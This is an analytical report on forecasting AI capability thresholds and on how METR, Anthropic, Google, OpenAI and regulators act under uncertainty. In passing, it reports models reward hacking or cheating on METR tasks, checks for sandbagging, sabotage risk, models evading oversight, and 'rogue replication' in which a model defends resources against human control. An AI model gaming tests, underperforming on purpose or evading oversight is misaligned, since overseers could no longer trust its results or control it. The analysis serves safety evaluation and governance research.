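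Small choices in the analysis also have large effects when a model is close to the limit of the suite. METR recalculated the result for Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve drop more steeply. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the time horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Both figures lie inside the published interval, but a company using the central rule would have seen its estimate fall by a quarter or more without any change in the model.

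Adding new tasks has helped only temporarily. In February 2026, soon after the expansion, METR (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of it. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that relevant capabilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that their update added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

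Longer tasks can restore the upper side of the band for work that a computer can check. They help less with a threshold for automated AI research, which also requires deciding what is worth investigating. Models may reach time horizons above 40 hours on checkable tasks well before they can make that decision, so an alarm based on time horizons could come early.

### METR's bound for OpenAI

METR studied GPT-5.1-Codex-Max mainly to judge what OpenAI might develop next. It considered two dangers: a model that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and "rogue replication", in which a model acquires and defends the resources it needs to run without human control. METR tried to put an upper bound on OpenAI's capabilities over the following six months, then asked whether a model at that bound could pose either danger.

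To calculate the projection, METR first used a bootstrap to produce many plausible pairs of values, each consisting of a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It then extended each pair into the future, starting 60 days before the model's release to allow for the possibility that OpenAI already had a similar model internally. Finally, it took the 97.5th percentile of the results for each future date.

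The calculation gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR thought that most other ways of extending the trend would stay below 20 hours, and it used 20 hours as its conservative bound. At a doubling time of four months, going from 13 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours would take a little over two months.

METR then argued that a model with a 20-hour time horizon would still not be dangerous in these two ways. It would fail at least half the time on tasks like rebuilding a video game by interacting with it. The tasks it could complete 80% of the time would be about a quarter as long, so it would often fail at a day's work. METR also expected the model to perform worse in real use than on tests, because earlier models that could solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

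If reviewing and correcting a model's code takes a person more than a tenth of the time they would need to write it themselves, they can't work ten times faster, however quickly the model writes. METR concluded that a tenfold speed-up would require almost complete automation of engineering, which it thought unlikely at 20 hours. Replication would require a model to work reliably while police or fraud investigators tried to stop it, which METR considered very unlikely.

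### What METR measured by spring 2026

In April 2026, METR published a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 of about 5.7 hours, as Smith reported. This was well below the projected upper figure of 13 hours 25 minutes. It also fell between two estimates from the central trend. Starting from 2 hours 42 minutes, five months of growth gives 4.4 hours with a seven-month doubling time and 6.4 hours with a four-month one.

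The 5.7-hour result depended on how METR treated reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. METR's standard rule counts such attempts as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised it to about 13 hours, almost exactly the projected upper figure.

METR had also switched to the expanded suite since making the projection. GPT-5's time horizon was 55% longer on that suite than on the first one, so an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes might be nearly 21 hours on the new one. That would put OpenAI's measured result further below the bound.

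Anthropic's models came much closer to the figure. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February, and Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, reached at least 16. The projection covered only OpenAI, so these results do not contradict it. Anthropic had also started from a higher level, so if METR had applied the same fivefold multiple to Claude Opus 4.5, the upper figure would have been about 24 hours. That is above the central estimate for Mythos Preview but well inside its interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

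The bound therefore held for the OpenAI models that METR measured. METR had set out to bound every model inside the company, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the bound held for all of them. A later measurement, of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, was much less clear because the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. R&D World gives the time horizon as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

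### Reassurance needs a sounder bound

METR used its upper bound to support the conclusion that the risk was low, whereas under the upper-bound rule the bound serves as a warning. The same omissions weaken a reassurance more than they weaken a warning.

Suppose a company publishes a band that is too narrow because it leaves out a possible break in the trend. If the upper bound reaches the threshold anyway, the company is right to escalate, since a wider band would reach it too. But if the upper bound falls short, the company won't escalate, even though a wider band might have reached the threshold.

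If the worked example had a central estimate of 13.3 hours for the end of the look-ahead period and a band factor of 3, the upper bound would be 40 hours, exactly at the threshold, and the chance of ending above it would be 5%. If the true band factor were 5, that chance would be 13%. If the original band were right as long as the trend held, but there were a 10% chance of a break in the trend that made the chance of crossing 50%, the total chance would be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50%, or 9.5%. In that case, a company that had reassured its board with the 5% figure would have understated the risk by about half.

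If the band is too wide, a warning based on it is weaker, but a reassurance is still sound. For example, the first interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extended to 20 hours largely because the suite lacked long tasks.

METR built margins into its argument by using a high percentile, moving the starting date back by 60 days, rounding up to 20 hours and expecting models to do worse in practice than in tests. It also checked whether its test might understate the model's ability. Of 385 attempts on the longer tasks, METR judged 14 to be cheating and counted them as failures, which lowered the central estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes and the upper end of the interval from 10 hours to 6.

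When METR accepted the cheating attempts and removed seven faulty tasks, the estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. The upper end for the existing model was then already above the 13 hours 25 minutes projected for April, a figure that did not include the uncertainty from these scoring and task choices. METR still thought this was far from concerning, and it may have been right, since it considered even 20 hours safe.

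Some of the support for the bound came from OpenAI, which assured METR that it had not suppressed relevant capabilities and had shared any method known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this independently. OpenAI also gave METR confidential information related to the assumptions behind the 20-hour bound, but METR made its own judgment that those assumptions were reasonable. METR also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test, and found no sign of it in 81 records of the model's reasoning, though it described this evidence as weak. A model that concealed its abilities would lower both the central estimate and the upper bound, so using a higher percentile would give little protection.

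### Breaks in the trend

The report's main assumption was that the trend would continue. METR said it could not rule out a break caused by a new algorithm or an especially large increase in computing power, and that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months. Even a moderate break can raise the central path almost to the upper bound. In the worked example, if the doubling time fell from four months to two just after the company made its projection, the central path would reach 80 hours in six months, compared with an upper bound of 85.

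Breaks are also hard to recognise while they are happening. In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues suspected that progress had accelerated in 2024 but found the difference hard to distinguish from noise. In its progress report for that summer, METR (2025) still said only that capabilities may have been advancing faster than the long-term trend. The expanded suite gave clearer evidence in January 2026, about two years after the faster growth seems to have begun. A company that waited to be that certain would have used too low an upper bound in the meantime.

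OpenAI's pretraining loss may show a sharper break. This loss measures how badly a language model predicts text during pretraining, the first stage of building it. In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of the loss, measured on its own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would have suggested a slowdown. A bootstrap of the 2022–2025 figures would not have produced an upper bound near the new pace.

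Loss does not measure danger, and time horizons have shown no comparable jump, with their doubling time falling only from about 4.3 months to 3.6. The gap could mean that better prediction takes time to turn into better work, or that it matters less than the loss figures suggest. Either way, a company that tracks only test results may be late to learn of a change in its training methods. METR wrote in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that forward-looking assessments should ideally specify inputs such as computing power and calendar time.

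Kwa and colleagues thought that once time horizons reached tens of hours, AI would begin to automate a substantial part of AI research, which would speed up further progress. This is a reason to expect the trend to break at the levels that matter for safety. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If a threshold marks the point where AI speeds up its own development, a trend fitted to earlier data will probably underestimate progress as models approach it.

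### The record of forecasts so far

GPT-5 was an early test of the upper bound. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025, and a 212-day doubling time would have raised the frontier to about 100 minutes by August. GPT-5 reached 137 minutes that month, near the upper edge of METR's earlier forecasts.

More aggressive expectations proved too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought eight-hour time horizons by August. The actual time horizon that month was less than a third of that. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later, so a company that had escalated based on the fast scenario would have raised the alarm early.

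By November 2026, the best models had a time horizon of about a working week, already around the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast for the end of the year. In March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised her end-of-year guess to more than 100 hours. That revision now looks too high, at least on METR's updated suite. The Opus 4.6 result came from a nearly saturated test and had a very wide confidence interval, so it may have been a poor reason to raise the forecast by so much.

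In these cases, forecasts based on the long-run trend were too low, and those based on a sudden acceleration were too high. The outcomes fell in the upper part of the cautious forecasters' bands without going far beyond them. This supports paying attention to the upper bound, but the cases overlap in time and all reflect the same acceleration, so they are little more than one test.

A single success is also very weak evidence that a high-percentile bound is reliable. METR's bound should hold 97.5% of the time if the method is sound, but a method whose bound failed 10% of the time would still have had a 90% chance of holding in April 2026. To show with 95% confidence that a 95th-percentile bound fails no more than 5% of the time, a company would need 59 independent projections with no failures. At one projection every six months, that would take almost 30 years.

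Forecasting several benchmarks at once would produce results faster. Pimpale and colleagues (2025) made a start on this by predicting benchmark scores from computing power and other measures, as Kwa and colleagues note. But an unexpected advance would probably raise many scores in the same half-year, so ten benchmarks would provide far fewer than ten independent checks. For now, a company that describes its upper bound as a 95th percentile relies mostly on its statistical model and has very little experience of how often such bounds fail.

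## Which AI safety rules already act on what might be true?

METR tied its judgment about OpenAI to the 97.5th percentile of a projection. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contain no such figure, and neither do the main European and Californian rules. Several of these policies and rules still lead a company to act before anyone has established that a model has crossed a threshold.

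Existing AI safety rules act on what might be true in four ways. A company can keep a safety buffer by setting its tests to trigger below the dangerous level. It can take on the duty to rule a capability out, and strengthen its safeguards whenever it cannot. It can write a forecast into the threshold, so that the threshold counts as crossed once the company expects a model to cross it. Or it can classify a model as over the threshold as a precaution, while admitting that the evidence is incomplete. Anthropic has used all four since 2023.

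### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic (2023) issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Models at the time were ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model became too capable for the security measures protecting it.

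A developer can easily overshoot such a limit, because thorough tests take time and training may continue while they run. Anthropic therefore set its tests to trigger early. It measured growth in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to build the model without improvements in training methods. It aimed for a 6x gap between the level that triggered the tests and the level it was worried about, and promised to test again after every 4x increase.

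A model that falls just short of triggering one test may grow by a factor of 4 before the next, leaving a factor of 1.5 (6/4) before the dangerous level. This remainder was the allowance for training during the evaluation. How long it lasts depends on the pace of progress. A footnote in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives growth of 9x a year as an illustration. At that rate, the full 6x buffer lasts 9.8 months and the 1.5x remainder lasts 2.2 months. If progress became twice as fast, reaching 81x a year, both periods would halve.

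The tests for self-copying added more caution. They used tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks set off the alarm. If attempts were independent, a model with a 6.7% success rate per attempt would have an even chance of passing a task. On the curve METR fitted to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model has that success rate on tasks about 25 times longer than its time horizon, so a model with a ten-minute time horizon might have set off the alarm on four-hour tasks. A model that lacks a necessary skill fails every time, so real attempts are not independent and the true multiple would be smaller.

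If a test triggered before the stronger safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. If the evidence showed that the test was too cautious, Anthropic could replace it, but had to formally update the policy before resuming training. If the model really was close to the next level, training stayed paused until the security measures were in place.

Anthropic also promised to forecast each model's capabilities before training, including the chance that it would reach the next ASL. These forecasts were meant to inform executives and the board but did not require any action. A 40% chance of reaching ASL-3, for example, would not in itself have changed the training plan.

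### From a buffer to a duty of proof

A 6x buffer is of little use if the developer can't tell whether it exists. In October 2024, after a year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. Its methods could not predict a buffer's size with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought that this posed minimal risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly, but that it might need quantitative predictions later.

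It dropped the 6x figure from the policy. It also lengthened the interval between routine tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

The new version put the burden of proof on the company. That May, Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had already described the principle that the company would either demonstrate that dangerous capabilities were absent or act as if they were present. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets out the full procedure. A model needed a full assessment after a 4x increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Staff then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold, barring surprising advances in techniques that outsiders could apply to it.

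That case had four parts. Staff mapped how the model could contribute to a catastrophe. They ran tests that gave strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills. They tried to bring out its abilities using the resources a realistic attacker would have, and they forecast how much its results might improve before the next full assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether the case was good enough. If it was not, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

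If vague evidence produces a wide band whose middle is below the threshold, the central rule lets the company wait, but this duty to rule out a crossing requires it to act. Anthropic expected this, noting that there might be a substantial period when a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still could not exclude the risk.

The duty resembles an upper-bound rule, but it doesn't specify what probability counts as "unlikely". In the worked example, it would have required action 4.3 months ago if "unlikely" means a chance below 5%, but only 1.2 months ago if it means a chance below 20%. Anthropic hasn't published a figure, so outsiders can't tell which meaning it applies. The forecasts were also still informal, and Anthropic hoped to improve them enough to rely on them for judgments about risk.

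### The safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In February 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold for weapons assistance to need only ASL-2 safeguards. That threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved on some tests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. Because of that forecast, it began preparing to release a model under ASL-3 safeguards, which it first did in May 2025.

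After that launch, Anthropic decided to put the stronger safeguards on its next top model, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them and expected to improve them through use.

Claude Opus 4, the next top model, did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it was still investigating whether the model was over the threshold. It could no longer rule that out, though it did rule out the need for ASL-4 safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation, had improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold.

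Anthropic switched on two sets of safeguards. One set, against misuse, used classifiers, AI models that monitor requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. The company added slower monitoring after the fact, rewards for people who reported ways around the classifiers, and exemptions for vetted users with legitimate needs.

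The company used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. For instance, two people had to authorize access to the weights, and the company limited how fast data could leave its secure computing environments. Because the weights are very large files, copying them out under this limit would take a long time, which gives the company a better chance of noticing.

These measures used moderate extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions, but Anthropic did not have to withhold the model. Because a false alarm would have done little harm, even a fairly small chance that the model had crossed the threshold could justify them.

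Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust the ASL-3 safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold, but it kept them. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it had been working to improve the safeguards since activating them, and its new policy included a plan to maintain or strengthen them.

More testing had not settled how risky Anthropic's models were in biology. The models now passed most of the tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. The company had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

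The escalation is therefore hard to classify as either a false alarm or a timely response. Anthropic described the costs as reasonable, and later models could use the same safeguards, so the company lost little by acting early. An offer to withdraw safeguards has limited value when the next model may need them before anyone finishes studying the last one.

The uncertainty was a bigger problem outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other developers and governments to act, but it found that a precaution taken under uncertainty was a weak argument for action.

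### What version 3 changed

Ruling out automated research was also becoming harder. Version 2.2 had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company could rule this out by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. That method stops working once models can do such tasks, and METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

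On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had determined Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar analysis, so Anthropic met part of that requirement without declaring that the model had crossed it.

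Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The burden of proof remains mainly in the recommendations, under which a developer should make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic said it could not commit to meeting these recommendations on its own. But it promised to require such an argument, and to delay development if necessary, when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

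Anthropic said it loosened its commitment because the evidence was ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and the safeguards needed at higher capability levels were difficult to achieve. It cited a judgment by the research organization RAND that the strictest standard for protecting model weights is not currently possible to meet. If the required safeguards exist, a company can act as though a threshold has been crossed and continue its work. If they don't exist, the same duty could force it to stop while the crossing is still uncertain. But Anthropic loosened its commitment at the levels where crossing a threshold without safeguards would do the most harm.

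*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary published the same day, acknowledged the move away from "hard commitments". It also noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

Some thresholds in version 3 set a low standard of proof. One applies when AI systems have extensive access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic effects later. In version 3.0, the threshold for automated research required Anthropic to determine that a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By version 3.4, in July 2026, one way to meet it was to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress plausibly due to automation.

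### Google's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind sets an early warning for each of its main capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) calls these warnings alert thresholds. An alert should go off when a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google can base the alert on test results, expert assessments and other information.

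Suppose the company in the worked example carried out a full assessment every six months. If it set the alert at a time horizon of 14.1 hours, a model just below that level would have almost an even chance of crossing the 40-hour threshold before the next assessment. An alert at 4.7 hours would reduce that chance to about 5%. Either alert could fit Google's condition that a model "may" reach the critical level, and the framework does not specify how large the safety buffer should be.

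The look-ahead period has no fixed length either. Google does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if the gain in capability is large enough to undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. An alert that gives enough warning when assessments are three months apart may not give enough when they are nine months apart. Google may test more often or adjust its alerts if progress seems too fast for the existing buffer.

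When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response plan, which in most cases would apply safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold to keep the buffer appropriate. The update could correct a badly placed threshold, but it could also remove a warning that was justified. Anthropic's first policy also let the company replace an over-cautious test, but only after it had paused training and updated the policy.

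For AI research, Google depends heavily on the alert because a model reaches one of the critical levels only after people have used it to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than the historical rate. By then, much of the time to prepare may have passed. The framework lets Google use information about its own research progress to judge whether it is near that level, though.

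In April, Google also introduced a lower tier, called tracked capability levels, for harms that are significant but less than severe. One of these levels applies when a model is capable enough at evading basic oversight that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Being unable to rule out a danger is part of the definition. The response is milder than at a critical level. Google periodically assesses the remaining risk and, if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

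### OpenAI's precautionary classifications

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release. The thresholds describe what a model can do, so on a strict reading the company could wait for proof that a model has reached one before acting.

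OpenAI has often acted before a dangerous capability was confirmed. In June 2025, it wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach its High capability level in biology and was putting safeguards in place. In July, it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, it classified GPT-5's reasoning model the same way.

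In February 2026, OpenAI extended the practice to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, again without definitive evidence that the model had reached the High capability threshold. OpenAI later cited its preparations in biology as a precedent when it described its response to the cyber capabilities of another model, Astra.

Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI released its model with stronger safeguards and left open whether it had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic's policy at the time required it to act if it could not show that a crossing was unlikely. OpenAI decided case by case, and taking a precaution with one model does not oblige it to do the same with the next, when the safeguards may be more burdensome.

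The Preparedness Framework still governs these decisions. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. The statement accompanied the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document that explains how OpenAI's practices align with new rules in Europe and California.

### European margins and Californian transparency

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to an explicit rule about uncertainty than any of these company policies. The Code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models.

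Signatories to the Code define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They then decide whether each risk is acceptable after allowing for a safety margin. The margin must cover improvements in a model after its assessment, errors in the assessment, and safeguards that fail or that someone bypasses. The Code's factors for judging assessment error include weak elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A company whose earlier upper bounds had often proved too low would therefore have a reason to widen its margin.

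If a risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably soon become so, a signatory to the Code has to deal with it before going further, which may mean adding safeguards, restricting the model or keeping it off the market. The Code does not set a percentile for the margin or a number of months for "soon".

Signatories also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The company in the worked example could report a central estimate of eight months and a range from 1.7 to 14.3 months. The Code does not require it to plan for the early end of that range. The estimate goes into a document that the EU's AI Office can examine, but an early date does not automatically trigger safeguards.

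California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no comparable requirement for margins or forecasts. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they apply safeguards. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of very serious harm, such as more than 50 deaths or injuries from a single incident, but sets no probability at which a developer must act.

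A developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company wrote an upper-bound rule into its framework, the state could enforce it. The risk of a penalty may also discourage companies from including strict rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both address the legal requirements in documents separate from their main safety policies, and OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law.

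The table compares the evidence that triggers action under each rule. "Look-ahead period" means how far ahead the company has to consider possible changes, even where no one has specified a number of months.

| Rule | Standard of proof | Look-ahead period | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | A test triggers, with an intended buffer of 6x effective compute | Until the next test, after 4x growth or three months | Activate the next level's safeguards, or pause training if they are not ready |
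| Anthropic, version 2.2 | The company cannot show that a crossing is unlikely | Until the next full assessment, after 4x growth or six months of other improvements | Treat the threshold as crossed and apply ASL-3 safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Differs by threshold: sabotage is plausible, or the company observes or expects doubled progress plausibly due to automation | No fixed period for the expected doubling | Follow the company's own safety plans and explain the risk in public reports |
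| Google, version 3.1 | A model may reach a critical level | Until the next full assessment, with no fixed interval | Assess the model and prepare a response, which may include moving the alert |
| OpenAI's precautionary classifications | The company chooses caution without definitive evidence | No fixed period | Apply High safeguards before release |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk is unacceptable after a safety margin, or will foreseeably soon be so | "Soon", plus an estimated date for exceeding the highest tier reached | Add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it |
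| California's SB 53 | The developer sets its own | None required | Publish a framework and comply with it |

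## What happened at Anthropic's acceleration threshold in 2026?

In 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether AI had doubled the pace at which its models were improving. Its internal estimate that summer was a speedup of just below 2x. In August it told the public that it had not reached this threshold, and in November it told investors that it had.

### The acceleration test

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. The first is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second, disputed way is "dramatic acceleration", which requires the company to "observe or expect" double the baseline rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. It must also be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than causes such as extra staff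 or computing power.

"Expect" and "plausible" set different standards of proof. People usually say they expect something when they think it more likely than not, so a forecast would meet the first condition once its central estimate reached 2. An explanation can be plausible at a probability of 20%, or perhaps 5%, so the second condition works more like an upper-bound rule. Anthropic doesn't give a percentage for either word.

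The test is therefore strict about the pace of progress but lenient about its cause. The leniency is justified because benchmarks give at least a rough measure of the pace, but to isolate the cause, Anthropic would have to know how fast the same staff would have worked without AI. If the policy required proof of the cause, the company might never reach the threshold, however fast its models improved.

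The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Requiring both prevents an unusually slow period from making the threshold easier to reach. In July 2026, Anthropic also revised the wording to exclude cases where progress is steady or slowing but would be much slower without AI. It wants to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, in which each generation of models speeds up work on the next, and admits this has been difficult to turn into a test.

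Doubling the pace takes much more than doubling the output of researchers. The policy's illustrative growth of 9x a year combines 3x from computing power and 3x from better methods. At the doubled pace of 81x, if computing power still grows 3x, better methods must contribute 27x, which is three years of improvement in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter about equally for finding better methods. The rate of discovery then grows with the square root of labor, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labor. Cotra estimates the required increase in labor at 4 to 9 times at the start of the acceleration and perhaps 10 times by now, because each further improvement is harder to find.

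In the worked example, the upper-bound rule's lead over the central rule would fall from 6.3 months to 3.2 if the pace doubled. A company that crosses the acceleration threshold therefore gets half as much warning of its other thresholds.

### The August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August and covered the company's models as of July 15, a week after version 3.4 took effect. It said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had also become less confident that it was below the threshold.

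The report disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2. Anthropic planned to keep it internal but was not slowing development in general, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2's lead over Mythos 5, the company's best released model, depended on the measure. Anthropic tracks progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on that index, or about a month of progress by Mowshowitz's estimate in *Anthropic Risk Report*. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

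METR also read a private version of the report, which was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this figure more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

That sentence did not meet the policy's threshold. Anthropic considered it plausible that the pace had doubled, but under the policy, "plausible" is enough only for the cause. For the pace, the company had to observe or expect a doubling. The August conclusion was therefore consistent with the wording of version 3.4. If the policy had used "plausible" in both places, Anthropic's private assessment would have met the threshold.

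### What METR found

METR published its findings on November 5, in two parts. The first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the July 15 models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which METR described as an early warning. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

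In the policy's illustration, an acceleration of 1.97 corresponds to 76x growth in a year, compared with 81x at the threshold. METR's measurements were far too imprecise to distinguish the two.

The other publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered a later period. From August 12 to October 29, METR studied staff surveys, training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not try the unreleased models itself. Most of the team concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

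The table gives METR's estimates, as Brinsa and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, report them.

| Basis | Acceleration | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Same index, other assumptions about task difficulty | varies | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 | none reported |
| Overall judgment, including redacted evidence | about 2 | 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

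The range from 1.3 to 3 was a looser judgment than a confidence interval, though Mowshowitz presents it as one. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is formal, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumption about task difficulty. METR thought most alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the true uncertainty is greater.

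METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, and tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October. If the overall pace was twice the baseline, the other causes alone would have raised it to only about 1.2 times the baseline. METR thought these other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. The policy's condition about the cause still seems easy to meet, so the main dispute is about the size of the acceleration.

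METR's estimate also does not directly measure what the policy tests. It compares recent progress with one particular period, while the policy requires comparing it with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a time before late 2025, which may have made the later increase look larger. Most of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, but the policy refers to capabilities as a whole.

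### The threshold in Anthropic's filings

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and made securities filings on October 26, November 2 and November 10. In the first week of November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. The model's system card, which describes its abilities and safety, stated that the threshold had not been met. A day later, the amended filing declared that the company had met it. Anthropic based this declaration on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones.

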